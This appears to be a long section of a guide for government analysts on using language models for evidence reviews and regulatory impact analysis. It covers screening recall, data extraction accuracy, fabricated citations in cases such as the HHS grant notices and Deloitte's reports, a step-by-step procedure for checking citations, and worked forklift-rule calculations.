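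Whether 95 percent is realistic depends mostly on the review. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026), two models kept between 90 and 100 percent of the eligible studies in five health reviews, after researchers had refined the prompts to favour recall. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues gave a small model extra training for one review, and it reached 91 percent recall and 86 percent specificity. But people had already rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts for that review, so most of the work was already done. Without special training, results can be much worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), two models that researchers ran on their own machines kept 67.5 and 80 percent of the eligible studies.

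The worst figures come from software engineering. Huotala and colleagues ran eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of papers from 24 reviews. On average the models missed 59 percent of the relevant papers, while seven older models had missed 49 percent. The newer models were stricter, which reduced false alarms but excluded more relevant papers. On the full set of papers, the share missed ranged from 18 percent in one review to 85 percent in another, a far wider spread than the one between models. Some of the criteria concerned facts that no abstract contains, which accounts for some of the misses. Still, a department can't assume that a newer model will screen better, or that a model that scores well on drug trials will also do well on labour economics.

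People miss studies too. Flemyng and colleagues cite a trial in which a single person screening abstracts missed 13 percent of the relevant ones. In the review that Figalová and colleagues studied, on what people read into each other's gaze, the lead reviewer, the student team and GPT-5.4 each found 82 or 83 percent of the 316 eligible records. GPT-5.4 received the records in files of about 100. When it got all 1,131 at once, it found only 67 percent. A second run with the same files and instructions had almost the same recall, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible, which an assurer who sees only the overall score would not notice.

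The most useful result from that study is for pairs of screeners, where a record was kept if either screener kept it. The lead reviewer and the students together found 98 percent of the eligible records, and the lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 found 97 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers could confirm a record as eligible only if at least one of four screeners had kept it, and the lead reviewer, the students and GPT-5.4 were three of those four. The lead reviewer also made the final decisions. Even so, the result supports the advice that Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) give on behalf of Cochrane's rapid review group in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*. They oppose fully automating any step with AI, but they encourage a lone reviewer to use it as a second check, for instance on the abstracts that the reviewer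 has discarded.

There is no agreement on how much recall is enough. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest in the field. Their typical answers for screening with AI were between 85 and 92.5 percent, and some respondents were unsure what recall meant. A department would do better to work out how many missing studies could change its decision, as in the heat example, and set its recall target from that.

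### Extracting and appraising

Suppose a study reports that heat illness fell from 10 percent of workers to 8 percent. That is a fall of 2 percentage points, or 20 percent in relative terms, and the impact analysis needs the relative figure. If the form for recording results has a single field for "the effect", some entries will give one figure and some the other. Separate fields for the two illness rates avoid this problem, whether a person or a model fills in the form.

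Measured accuracy in data extraction varies widely. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a test on health economics research, AI-assisted extraction was right 73 percent of the time on average and was not fully correct for any study. Errors were most common for costs, where a quarter of entries were wrong, and costs are what a regulatory economist most needs. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, reports scores of 89 to 92 percent for two tools, but 4 percent of the extracted data was invented. Most such tests use health research. According to *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025), it is unclear how well models extract data from designs other than randomized trials. Much of the research on heat at work probably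 uses other designs.

These figures are less alarming when compared with those for people. Gartlehner and colleagues cite research in which people made errors in up to half of the items they extracted, depending on their experience and the topic. Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person and one AI tool each extract the data, and that a second person resolve any differences. Suppose the person gets 20 percent of 600 numbers wrong and the model gets 14 percent wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 17 numbers, and comparing the two sets will expose nearly all the other errors. In practice, both will be wrong on more numbers than that, because both can misread a badly laid-out table.

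Appraisal means judging whether a study's design supports its result. For example, a sugar mill might introduce breaks, shade and water in the same month and then see less kidney damage. A model can find the sentence in the study that dates each change, but someone has to judge how much the study shows about breaks alone, and the estimated effect of the rule depends on that judgment. Models may do well on some checklist questions and badly on others. Thomas and Hair expect this variation, and they point out that proper testing requires a set of expert ratings, which is slow to produce. The K4DD researchers found their tools less useful for judging the quality of sources than for getting to know a topic. Until a department has tested its own model on studies its experts have already rated, people should do the rating and use the model only to find the relevant passages.

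### Combining the results without claiming too much

Thomas and Hair warn that "summarisation is not synthesis". Synthesis means working out what a set of studies shows together, including why they disagree and which deserve more weight. A model can summarise each of sixty studies well and still not give the minister a usable estimate.

Summaries also tend to become broader as they get shorter. Suppose a study found that kidney damage fell by a fifth among 200 cane cutters at one mill after a season of breaks with shade and water. A model might first summarize this as "breaks reduced kidney damage among agricultural workers," and then as "rest breaks protect outdoor workers." The last version would include roofers in Arizona, although the study covered only cane cutters. A quick check won't catch the error, because the citation is real and the direction of the effect is right.

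Researchers also overstate their own results, and a model can accurately repeat the overstated claim. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026) describes a trial in which people extracted data with and without a model. Accuracy was 100 percent both ways, and the paper concludes that using a model "is safe and maintains data quality standards". But those figures come from only nine answers with the model and eleven without, and nine correct answers out of nine are compatible with an error rate as high as 28 percent. A reviewer who checked a summary only against the paper's conclusions would find that they match and miss the overstatement.

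The safest method is to write conclusions from the extraction table, not the abstracts. For every sentence the minister will read, the analyst can list who was studied, where, for how long, with what design and how large the effect was. The analyst should then add any of these details that the sentence omits, unless they can defend the wider claim. It also helps to report a single study's findings in the past tense, as in "breaks reduced illness at two mills", because "breaks reduce illness" states a general law.

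### Whether it saves time

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began inside the British government, compared two complete reviews between January and March 2024 (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). It gave two junior researchers the same brief, on how the spread of technology affects UK growth and productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two research tools, Elicit and Consensus.

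| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23 percent less time. Before revisions, the researcher using AI was 36 hours ahead, but reviewers judged that draft weaker because its style was stilted and its points were poorly connected. Repairing it used up almost 9 of those hours. Claude also made mistakes where facts were hard to find. It once wrongly reported that a study did not cover the UK, because the paper mentioned the UK only in a footnote.

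The human and AI-assisted reviews reached broadly similar conclusions from mostly different sources. Sixteen sources appeared only in the human review, 18 only in the AI-assisted one and 4 in both. The AI-assisted review used older sources, with 8 of its 22 dating from before 2010, compared with 1 of 20 in the human review.

Each side had only one researcher, so nobody can separate the effect of the tools from differences between the two people, one of whom may work faster. Two people without AI might also have chosen different sources, given such a broad topic and only two weeks to search. The exercise does show that a junior researcher with 2024 tools could produce an acceptable review, and it shows where problems arose. Egan and colleagues call it a case study and say its results do not generalise. The 23 percent figure therefore should not appear in a business case for buying today's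 models.

The K4DD pilot was broader, with 10 researchers and 19 reports, but it measured opinions rather than accuracy. The researchers used three kinds of tool between October 2024 and April 2025. Avis and colleagues classed the tools as "ideal" for 4 of the 19 queries, "tolerable" for 1, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for 3. Comments on speed were positive in 44 percent of cases and negative in 6 percent, while comments on quality were slightly more often negative than positive. For legal reasons, researchers could not upload documents, and they were also told not to use AI to write the text. These rules excluded much of what had saved time in the 2024 comparison, so the pilot shows more about how the tools perform under cautious government rules than about what they can do.

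Newer trials have the same people work with and without AI, which avoids the problem of comparing two different people. In the small extraction trial with the perfect scores, participants took 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without, but the result was also compatible with the model making them slightly slower. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), two medical researchers each did half of their extraction tasks with AI. AI cut the average time per task from 114 seconds to 83, and accuracy was 85 percent with AI and 80 percent without. These trials cover only extraction, so they don't show whether revisions to a full report would use up the time saved.

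Cochrane has published the protocol for a larger study, CESAR, which will test AI tools in roughly 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It will compare people working alone, people working with AI and full automation on individual review tasks, according to slides from the National Academies. In the meantime, a department can measure its own savings by having each analyst extract data from half the studies with the model and half without, and counting the hours spent on both drafting and corrections.

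## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claim

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. New conditions required programmes to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how the body works in a state of health. The notices cited seven articles, but opponents of the policy who looked for them found only two as cited.

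### Hennepin County v. HHS

Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued over the notices, and over HHS's decision three days later to cancel nearly all existing grants. Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on August 19, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the notices cite studies that appear either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The opinion quotes a sworn statement by Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, who said that two of the seven articles seem to be made up and that three more did not appear in the journals named, though their authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere.

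Cooper held that the new policy is probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency action without adequate reasons. HHS cannot apply the policy while the case continues, but the court did not order the agency to restore the cancelled grants because Cooper was unsure the court had the power to do so. The ruling is preliminary. Cooper ruled on a hurried timetable without the agency's full record, and warns in the opinion that its conclusions may change. HHS had not filed a notice of appeal by September 1, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

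The citations fill one passage of a 61-page opinion that rests on several other grounds, though news coverage concentrated on them. HHS told grantees not to "normalize" teenage sex but didn't say what that meant. It offered no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere. It cut the main awards from five years to two without mentioning that it had earlier called shorter awards inadequate. The plaintiffs would probably have won at this stage even if every footnote had been correct. Still, Congress reserved three-quarters of the programme money for methods already proven to work, and HHS admitted in its notice that there was a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide. HHS's evidence was therefore weakest where it cited articles that nobody could find.

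Nobody has shown that HHS used AI. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) inferred it from the errors, and the judge's remark about a hallmark is also an inference. The government's *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) defended the policy as reasonable and said the agency had considered the available evidence, but its argument on the merits did not mention the citations. The inference is fairly strong, because a careless person may get a page number wrong but seldom attaches a real researcher to a made-up title in a real issue of a journal. Still, people occasionally invent references, and HHS's silence is not an admission. An assurer can leave the question open, because the citation needs fixing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

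### Four other cases

Four other documents had similar errors. The first was the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on childhood disease, from a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counts at least seven bad citations, four to papers that do not exist and three that misstate real ones. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes the second, a 237-page report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department. It contained invented research and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The others were Deloitte's health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, and South Africa's draft national AI policy.

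| Document | Who found the errors, and how | What the publisher said about AI | What happened to the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report, May 2025 | NOTUS, a news outlet, looked for the papers and contacted a supposed author | The White House blamed "formatting issues" and referred the question about AI to HHS | The government replaced the citations and weakened some claims |
| Deloitte for Australia, July 2025 | Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher, noticed a book credited to a law professor at the same university | The revised report disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI | Deloitte said they were unaffected, and refunded part of the fee |
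| Deloitte for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | The Independent, a local news site, looked for the papers and contacted a supposed author | Deloitte said it had used AI for a few citations but not to write the report | Deloitte stood by its recommendations |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | News24, a news site, checked the reference list | The minister called unchecked AI citations the most plausible explanation | The minister withdrew the whole draft |

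As far as the public record shows, outsiders found the errors in all five cases after publication. Some of these discoveries depended on luck. Rudge knew the law professor's work, had never heard of the book, and thought its title "sounded preposterous". If the report had credited the book to a little-known scholar abroad, Rudge might not have noticed the error. A department can't rely on having a reader with that kind of knowledge, especially before publication.

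The evidence of AI use also varies in strength. Deloitte admitted using AI in both of its cases. In the MAHA report, The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT users have reported seeing in its output. The only evidence for the HHS notices is the pattern of errors.

These five cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of error occurs. All of them were discovered because they cited works that do not exist, which anyone can check with a search engine. A real article cited for something it doesn't say is noticed only if somebody reads it, so government documents probably contain many more errors of that kind than the scandals suggest.

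### Why models invent references

A model without search tools writes a reference as it writes any other text, by generating one likely token after another. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models get some kinds of facts wrong more often than others. A model can learn a spelling rule from thousands of examples, but no rule predicts a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only its basic training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. References are similar, in that a researcher's name may appear in hundreds of documents while the volume and page numbers of a minor article appear in very few.

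Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

The wording of a request can make fabricated citations more likely. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that models often make something up when they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point". An official who asks for three studies showing that rest breaks prevent kidney disease assumes that three exist. The official could more safely ask what research has found about rest breaks and kidney disease, and add that "none found" is an acceptable answer.

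Measured rates of invented citations depend heavily on the model and the topic. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) tested two models without search by having them write short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. Of GPT-4's real citations, 24 percent had substantive errors, such as a wrong author or year. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research* (Linardon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on mental health. The model invented about 20 percent of its citations overall, but only 6 percent on depression and nearly 30 percent on two less-studied disorders. Policy questions are often little studied too. For example, there is a large literature on heat illness but a small one on how rest breaks affect roofers.

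The best comparison for a model with search comes from medicine. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) checked whether the web pages that models cited supported their answers. The pages GPT-4o cited when using search nearly always existed, but they did not support about 30 percent of its statements. Almost half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

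All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones probably do better, particularly at finding real papers. The figures are useful for comparing the two kinds of error, but should not be used as current rates in a risk assessment. A department can measure its own rates by checking 100 references from recent drafts and counting invented works and unsupported claims separately.

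### Three faults that need different checks

Fabricated citations are easy to check for, because the reviewer needs only a library catalogue or a journal's table of contents, and no knowledge of the subject.

A citation with wrong details refers to a real work but gets the title, journal, year or authors wrong. People make this mistake constantly, and it is often harmless, but it can also hide the fact that the work doesn't support the claim. One HHS reference was to an article on overlapping sexual relationships "Among Adolescents", by Lisa Manhart and three others. Manhart had written an article with almost the same title, in a different journal, about "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds". Correcting only the journal name would leave a study of adults cited as evidence about teenagers.

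Every detail of a citation can be correct even when the source doesn't support the claim, so a database search won't catch the problem. For example, HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) is a real article about the ruling in the HHS case. An official who cited its headline as proof that the court had restored the programmes' funding would be wrong, because the judge declined to restore the cancelled grants. A reviewer has to read the opinion to discover that.

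With search, a model can copy the title and authors from a real page, but it still has to check whether that page supports the sentence. It may have retrieved only an abstract or a news report of the study. It may also have written the sentence first and then attached the closest page it could find, which can produce a citation to a real work that covers the topic but doesn't support the claim.

Confirming that every cited source exists proves less when the model can search. Suppose a model without search produces 100 citations, of which 20 are invented, and a quarter of the 80 real ones don't support their claims. That makes 40 bad citations, and a check for existence finds half of them. Now suppose a model with search produces 100 citations and invents none, but a quarter still don't support their claims. The draft is better, with 25 bad citations instead of 40, but the number of real sources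 that don't support their claims has risen from 20 to 25. A department that checks only for existence will find none of these and conclude that it has no problem.

### A procedure for checking

Hennepin County included Talmor's account of how a legal assistant checked the seven articles, and a department could copy most of the method. The assistant first pasted each reference into Google and found exact matches for two. For the other five, the assistant looked up the cited journal issue, then the authors' websites, CVs and publication lists. One reference gave pages 1 to 8 of an issue whose printed articles start at page 388, so no article could have been on those pages.

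The procedure below adds a check on support, which takes longer.

1. List every reference beside every sentence that cites it. A study cited in four sentences needs four checks for support, and it may pass three of them.
2. Look up each reference in a record that the model did not write, such as a journal index, a library catalogue or the registry of digital object identifiers (DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers give to articles). Compare the title, authors, journal and year with the draft. A DOI that works is not enough, because it may lead to a different article.
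3. If the work does not turn up, search for the title alone, then the contents of the cited issue, then the authors' own lists of publications. Write down where you looked.
4. Mark the sentences that carry the conclusion. A sentence does so if the recommendation, or a number in the main calculation, would change if it were false.
5. For each of those sentences, open the full work and copy out the passage that supports it. Compare who the researchers studied, what they measured, how large the effect was and how confident they were. If no passage fits, narrow the sentence or delete it.
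6. Have the assurer repeat the fifth step on a random sample of the remaining sentences. If the sample contains a serious fault, check them all.

The Manhart reference shows why the steps need to come in this order. At the second step, the assistant found nothing by those four authors in the October 2011 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*. The third step led to the similar article about adults, in *Sexually Transmitted Diseases*. The fourth step is easy here, because HHS was using the article as evidence about how adolescents make sexual decisions, in a programme for adolescents. The citation fails at the fifth step because the article gives rates of infection among adults with several partners, so an official who stopped after the third step would have corrected the journal and kept a claim the article doesn't support.

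Failing to find a cited work is stronger evidence of fabrication for some works than for others. A journal issue has a complete table of contents, so an article missing from it was not in that issue. Another HHS reference was to a 2004 publication by the Life Issues Institute, an anti-abortion group. The assistant searched the institute's online library and the publications of a doctor with the cited author's surname, and did not find it. The work is probably invented, but a small organisation may not have put all its 2004 publications online. For government reports, conference papers and pamphlets, the reviewer should ask the publisher or the author before calling a work fabricated. Software that matches references against databases can clear most journal articles in minutes, but a person should check whatever it fails to match.

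A model can help with the fifth step by finding candidate passages in a long document. The reviewer should then find each passage in the document itself, because a model can misquote. Asking the model that wrote the draft whether its citations are correct provides very little evidence that they are.

### Why a sample is not enough for existence

Many departments check quality by sampling, which works badly when errors are rare but a single one can discredit a document. If a draft has 200 references, 4 of them invented, and a reviewer checks 20 at random, there is about a 65 percent chance (196/200 × 195/199 × … × 177/181) that the reviewer will miss all four and report a clean sample.

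The chance of finding the four rises slowly as the sample grows. The reviewer must check 105 references to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The same chance of finding all four requires checking 198, so it makes sense to check all 200.

Checking that every reference exists is feasible, but checking that every one supports its claim may take too long. Suppose a briefing on the rest-break rule has 200 references, each supporting one sentence. If it takes 2 minutes to confirm that a work exists and 20 minutes to confirm that it supports the sentence, checking all 200 would take about 7 hours for existence and 67 hours for support. Suppose also that the conclusion depends on only 25 of those sentences. These would include the share of heat illness that breaks prevent and the number of workers covered, but not how hot last summer was.

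| Check | References | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, for every reference | 200 | 6.7 |
| Support, for every sentence that carries the conclusion | 25 | 8.3 |
| Support, for a random sample of the rest | 30 of 175 | 10 |
| Total | | 25 |

Checking all 200 for both existence and support would take about 73 hours. Under the shorter plan, even if the sample of 30 has no faults, as many as 10 percent of the other sentences could be unsupported, by the rule of thumb for samples with no cases. That risk is tolerable for background material but not for the 25. The plan also depends on marking the right sentences, so the assurer should look at the analyst's list before anyone starts reading. An analyst who believes a claim is obviously true is likely to leave it off.

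### Whether the findings survive the corrections

Both the White House and Deloitte said that the errors did not affect the substance of their reports. This defence can be true, because writers sometimes add a reference to a statement that everyone in the field accepts, and a bad footnote doesn't make the statement false. Readers can test the defence by comparing each sentence before and after the correction, as Tuquero did for the MAHA report.

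One claim was consistent with its replacement source, although the paper first cited for it does not exist. The original said that 20 to 25 percent of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15 to 20 percent symptoms of depression. The replacement, a 2024 report by the health research organisation KFF, gives 21 and 17 percent.

The original also said that doctors overprescribe in "an estimated 25-40%" of mild asthma cases. Harold Farber, a lung specialist named as first author of the non-existent source, told NOTUS that this overgeneralised Farber's real research. The new version drops the figure and says only that there is evidence of overprescription of one type of drug, oral corticosteroids, in mild cases. Readers can no longer use the claim to estimate how many children take drugs they don't need.

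The meaning of a third claim changed. The original said antidepressant advertisements listed vague symptoms that overlap with normal teenage behaviour, and linked them to inappropriate requests from parents. The new version says advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use of several classes of drug among adolescents. It cites a 2006 study with data from 1994 to 2001, which can't show what advertisements do now.

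One of these three claims matched its source. Tuquero chose them as illustrations, so they don't give a rate for the whole report, but they do show that "formatting issues" was the wrong description.

Deloitte's claim that its changes "in no way impact or affect" the report's content, findings and recommendations is harder to assess. It deleted the invented references and the invented quotation, and according to Paoli, the revised report no longer cites the non-existent works by experts in law and software engineering. Deloitte is right if other evidence in the report supported the same points. Otherwise, it kept findings that had no evidence behind them. Deloitte could have settled this by publishing a list of the affected sentences with the remaining support for each.

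A real source found after a sentence is written is weaker support than it appears, because the person searching was looking for one that agrees. Suppose the heat briefing cites an invented reference for its claim that breaks prevent 20 percent of the harm. An official searches for a study that found 20 percent, finds one and replaces the footnote. The citation is now real and accurate, but the only visible sign of a problem is gone. If the research as a whole points to 15 percent, the rule loses $150 million a year instead of gaining the $200 million stated in the briefing.

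A better remedy is to delete the number along with the reference and look for the answer again. Whoever does this should see the question, "what share of heat illness do rest breaks prevent?", but not the old figure. If the new estimate is close to 20 percent, the department can say that the finding still stands and explain how it knows. If it is lower, the department needs to redo the impact analysis before the minister relies on it. This takes more work than replacing a footnote, so it makes sense only for sentences that the conclusion depends on. It is also best to do this before a decision, since American courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time.

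## Using a model to draft a regulatory impact analysis

After a finding passes the citation check, an analyst multiplies it by other numbers, and the minister may see only the total. A language model can draft nearly all of this work, including the code, but it can also supply a number that nobody measured.

A second invented rule from the labour department, also with illustrative figures, covers forklifts in warehouses. The country has 400,000 forklifts, and accidents with them kill 40 people a year. The rule would require driver training, at $100 per forklift a year, and sensors that warn of people nearby, at $200 per forklift a year. Together they cost $120 million a year. The draft estimates that the rule would prevent 25 percent of the deaths, or 10 a year.

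The department values each death avoided at $13 million. Such values come from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If a million people would each pay $13 to cut their chance of dying by one in a million, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Preventing ten deaths a year is worth $130 million, which is $10 million more than the rule costs. If the rule prevents only 20 percent of the deaths, or 8 a year, the benefit is $104 million, which is $16 million less than the cost. The rule breaks even at 9.2 deaths a year, or 23 percent.

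To extend these results over ten years, the analyst discounts each year's sum from the end of that year. If the ten sums are equal, their total present value is one year's sum multiplied by (1 − (1 + r)^−10)/r, where r is the discount rate. The multiplier is 8.53 at 3 percent and 7.02 at 7 percent.

| Deaths prevented a year | Net result a year | Ten-year value at 3% | Ten-year value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
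| 10 | +$10m | +$85m | +$70m |
| 8 | −$16m | −$136m | −$112m |

Whether the rule appears worthwhile depends on the share of deaths prevented, and either 20 or 25 percent would look reasonable in a draft. If the model made up the 25 percent, the conclusion is based on an invented number. The discount rate doesn't affect the conclusion here, because the costs and benefits arrive in the same years.

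### What a model can draft at each step

An impact analysis has eight steps, and a model can help with all of them.

| Step | What a model can draft | What needs a named source or tested code |
|---|---|---|
| State the problem | A first statement, with rival explanations of the harm | Records that show the harm and its size |
| Set the baseline (what happens without the rule) | A list of laws, trends and existing practices to consider | The text of each law, and data on what firms already do |
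| List alternatives | A long list, including weaker and narrower rules | Costs and effects for each option that officials keep |
| Estimate effects | The formula and the code | Effect sizes from the evidence review, counts from official data |
| Put money values on them | A list of effects, with a unit and price year for each | The department's official values and a published price index |
| Discount | The code | The rates in the 2003 Circular A-4, and code that passes tests with known answers |
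| Show who gains and loses | A table of groups and the payments between them | Data on costs and benefits by group |
| Report uncertainty | Code for the scenarios, and a plain explanation | Ranges from studies or from a recorded survey of experts |

### Errors that leave the arithmetic correct

Silver, in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, draws on 12 years at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to warn that a model's output reflects the framing of the prompt, which can lead to rules based on false premises or an incomplete statement of the problem. An official who asks why untrained forklift drivers cause so many deaths has already assumed that a lack of training is the problem. The accident reports might show that most victims were walking in aisles they shared with forklifts, in which case separate walkways could save more lives than training or sensors.

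Silver also gives an example of a baseline that a model could easily get wrong. A CFPB rule bans lenders from tying loan officers' pay to interest rates and other loan terms, and the bureau has said it is considering repeal. But if the rule were repealed, the far stricter statute behind it would automatically take effect. A model that assumed that repeal would leave no restrictions would report savings that lenders would not get.

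The choice of baseline can also reverse the result when a rule repeats what a statute already requires. Suppose that training accounts for 6 of the 10 deaths prevented, at a cost of $40 million a year, and that Congress already requires it. Against a pre-statute baseline, the rule still gains $10 million a year. Against a post-statute baseline, the rule adds only the sensors, which prevent 4 deaths worth $52 million at a cost of $80 million, a loss of $28 million. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) explains that the 2003 Circular A-4 recommends the pre-statute baseline where much of a rule restates requirements that may take effect without it. If the agency can separate out the parts where it has discretion, it may use the post-statute baseline for those. An analyst has to make and explain this choice, because a model asked only for "the net benefit" may pick one baseline without mentioning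 the other.

If Congress has not required training, training alone is an alternative that gains $38 million a year, almost four times as much as the full rule. A draft that compared the full rule only with doing nothing would recommend the full rule, and a reviewer who checked every sum would find no mistake. An official could also leave out the better option on purpose.

A model may rank options by the ratio of benefits to costs, which favours small options. Training only new drivers might cost $5 million and prevent one death, giving a ratio of 2.6 and a net benefit of $8 million. Training all drivers has a lower ratio, 1.95, but a net benefit of $38 million. For this reason, the Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis Frequently Asked Questions* advises agencies to emphasise net benefits.

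### Errors in the numbers

Invented parameters usually enter when the analyst estimates effects. Virginia's tool labelled its guesses, which is better than hiding them, but the label on the 25 percent is easy to lose once the code has used it to calculate 10 deaths and then $130 million. It is safer to have the model leave the cell blank, so that the calculation fails until someone fills it in. Silver adds that no model can retrieve what staff know but nobody has written down. An inspector might know, for example, that drivers disconnect sensors that beep all day.

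Statistical estimates need a similar division of labour. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) keeps the economist responsible for the estimator (the formula that turns data into an estimate), while the AI agent runs established estimators and reports the diagnostic tests.

A model can also do the measuring, for instance by counting forklift deaths in accident reports. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) shows that without a validation sample, the choice of model and prompt can sharply change the final estimate. Here, that sample would be a set of reports that people have classified by hand. If 4 of the 40 deaths the model counted involved machines the rule doesn't cover, and the model missed no forklift deaths, 25 percent of the remaining 36 is 9 deaths. The rule's costs then exceed its benefits by $3 million a year.

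Mixed price years are harder to spot, because each number is correct in its own document. Suppose an older analysis values a death avoided at $10 million, and prices have since risen by 30 percent, making the same value $13 million today. If a rule avoids 10 deaths a year and costs $120 million a year at today's prices, a model that copies the $10 million figure will report an annual loss of $20 million instead of a gain of $10 million. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), on oil and gas wells, provides the labels needed to avoid this error. Its summary table gives amounts in 2024 dollars and shows that future sums are discounted to 2025. Adding amounts discounted to different years without adjustment would also be wrong. At 7 percent, an amount discounted to 2027 is 14 percent larger than the same amount discounted to 2025.

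Readers tend to treat effects that have no money value in the draft as worth nothing. If the department reported the 10 deaths in a paragraph but left them out of the table, the table would show a cost of $120 million and no benefit. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises EPA for proposing to leave health benefits unquantified in its analysis of standards for combustion turbines, and argues that this tilts the analysis toward weaker regulation, since EPA had previously estimated such benefits to be large. The omission was EPA's policy, but a model that uses EPA's analysis as a template might repeat it for a rule where nobody had decided to leave anything out.

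In March, OMB (2026) published new discount rates for work such as deciding whether to lease or buy. According to the memo, they do not apply to regulatory analysis, but a model searching for the current federal discount rate could easily use them by mistake.

The result also depends on when the benefits begin. If firms pay for ten years from the start but the ten years of prevented deaths begin two years late, the 10-death case has a total net benefit of $22 million at a 3 percent discount rate and a total net cost of $45 million at 7 percent. Code that puts costs and benefits in the same years would miss the effect of this delay.

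A transfer is a payment that moves money between groups without creating or using up anything of value. If the forklift rule also made firms pay the treasury $20 million a year in fees, firms would lose what the treasury gained. A model that counts the revenue as a benefit but omits the cost to firms would turn the $16 million loss in the 8-death case into a $4 million gain. Under the Department of Transportation's guidance, agencies show transfers alongside costs and benefits, at both discount rates.

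Averages can also hide who bears the cost. A warehouse with one forklift may pay a trainer as much as a warehouse with ten, so $100 per forklift could be far too low for small firms. EPA's oil and gas analysis has separate sections on the ownership and finances of marginal wells, which produce little oil or gas. The forklift analysis would need similar data on small warehouses.

When a model is asked to report uncertainty, it should take the range from the studies. Adding 20 percent either way to every number is easy but uninformative. If the studies make it equally likely that the rule prevents 8 or 10 deaths, the average is 9, and the rule loses $3 million a year on average, although the draft's main estimate was a gain. The rule would break even on average if the higher figure had a 62 percent chance of being right. *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review,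 2026) points out that a tidy estimate is harder to produce when effects depend on factors outside the agency's control. One such factor here is whether drivers leave the sensors switched on.

### Putting every number in one table

A parameter table lists each number used in the calculation and its source. It can also show how much each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for the rule to only break even. The values and sources below are illustrative.

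| Parameter | Value | Source | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts covered | 400,000 | Equipment census, 2025 | 433,000 |
| Cost per forklift a year | $300, in 2025 prices | Quotes from six suppliers | $325 |
| Deaths a year without the rule | 40 | Accident register, five-year average | 37 |
| Share of deaths prevented | 25% | None (the model supplied it) | 23% |
| Value per death avoided | $13m, in 2025 prices | Department guidance | $12m |
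| Discount rates | 3% and 7% | Circular A-4, 2003 version | None |

An error of about 8 percent in any of the first five numbers would wipe out the gain, so all of them deserve care. Four have a source that the growers' economist or the union's economist from the earlier example could read and dispute, but the fifth has none. That number might appear in the draft only as "the rule would prevent 10 deaths a year", which sounds like a finding.

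The code should read its inputs only from this table. An assurer can then search the program for numbers that someone typed in directly. The entries in the source column need the same citation check as any other reference.

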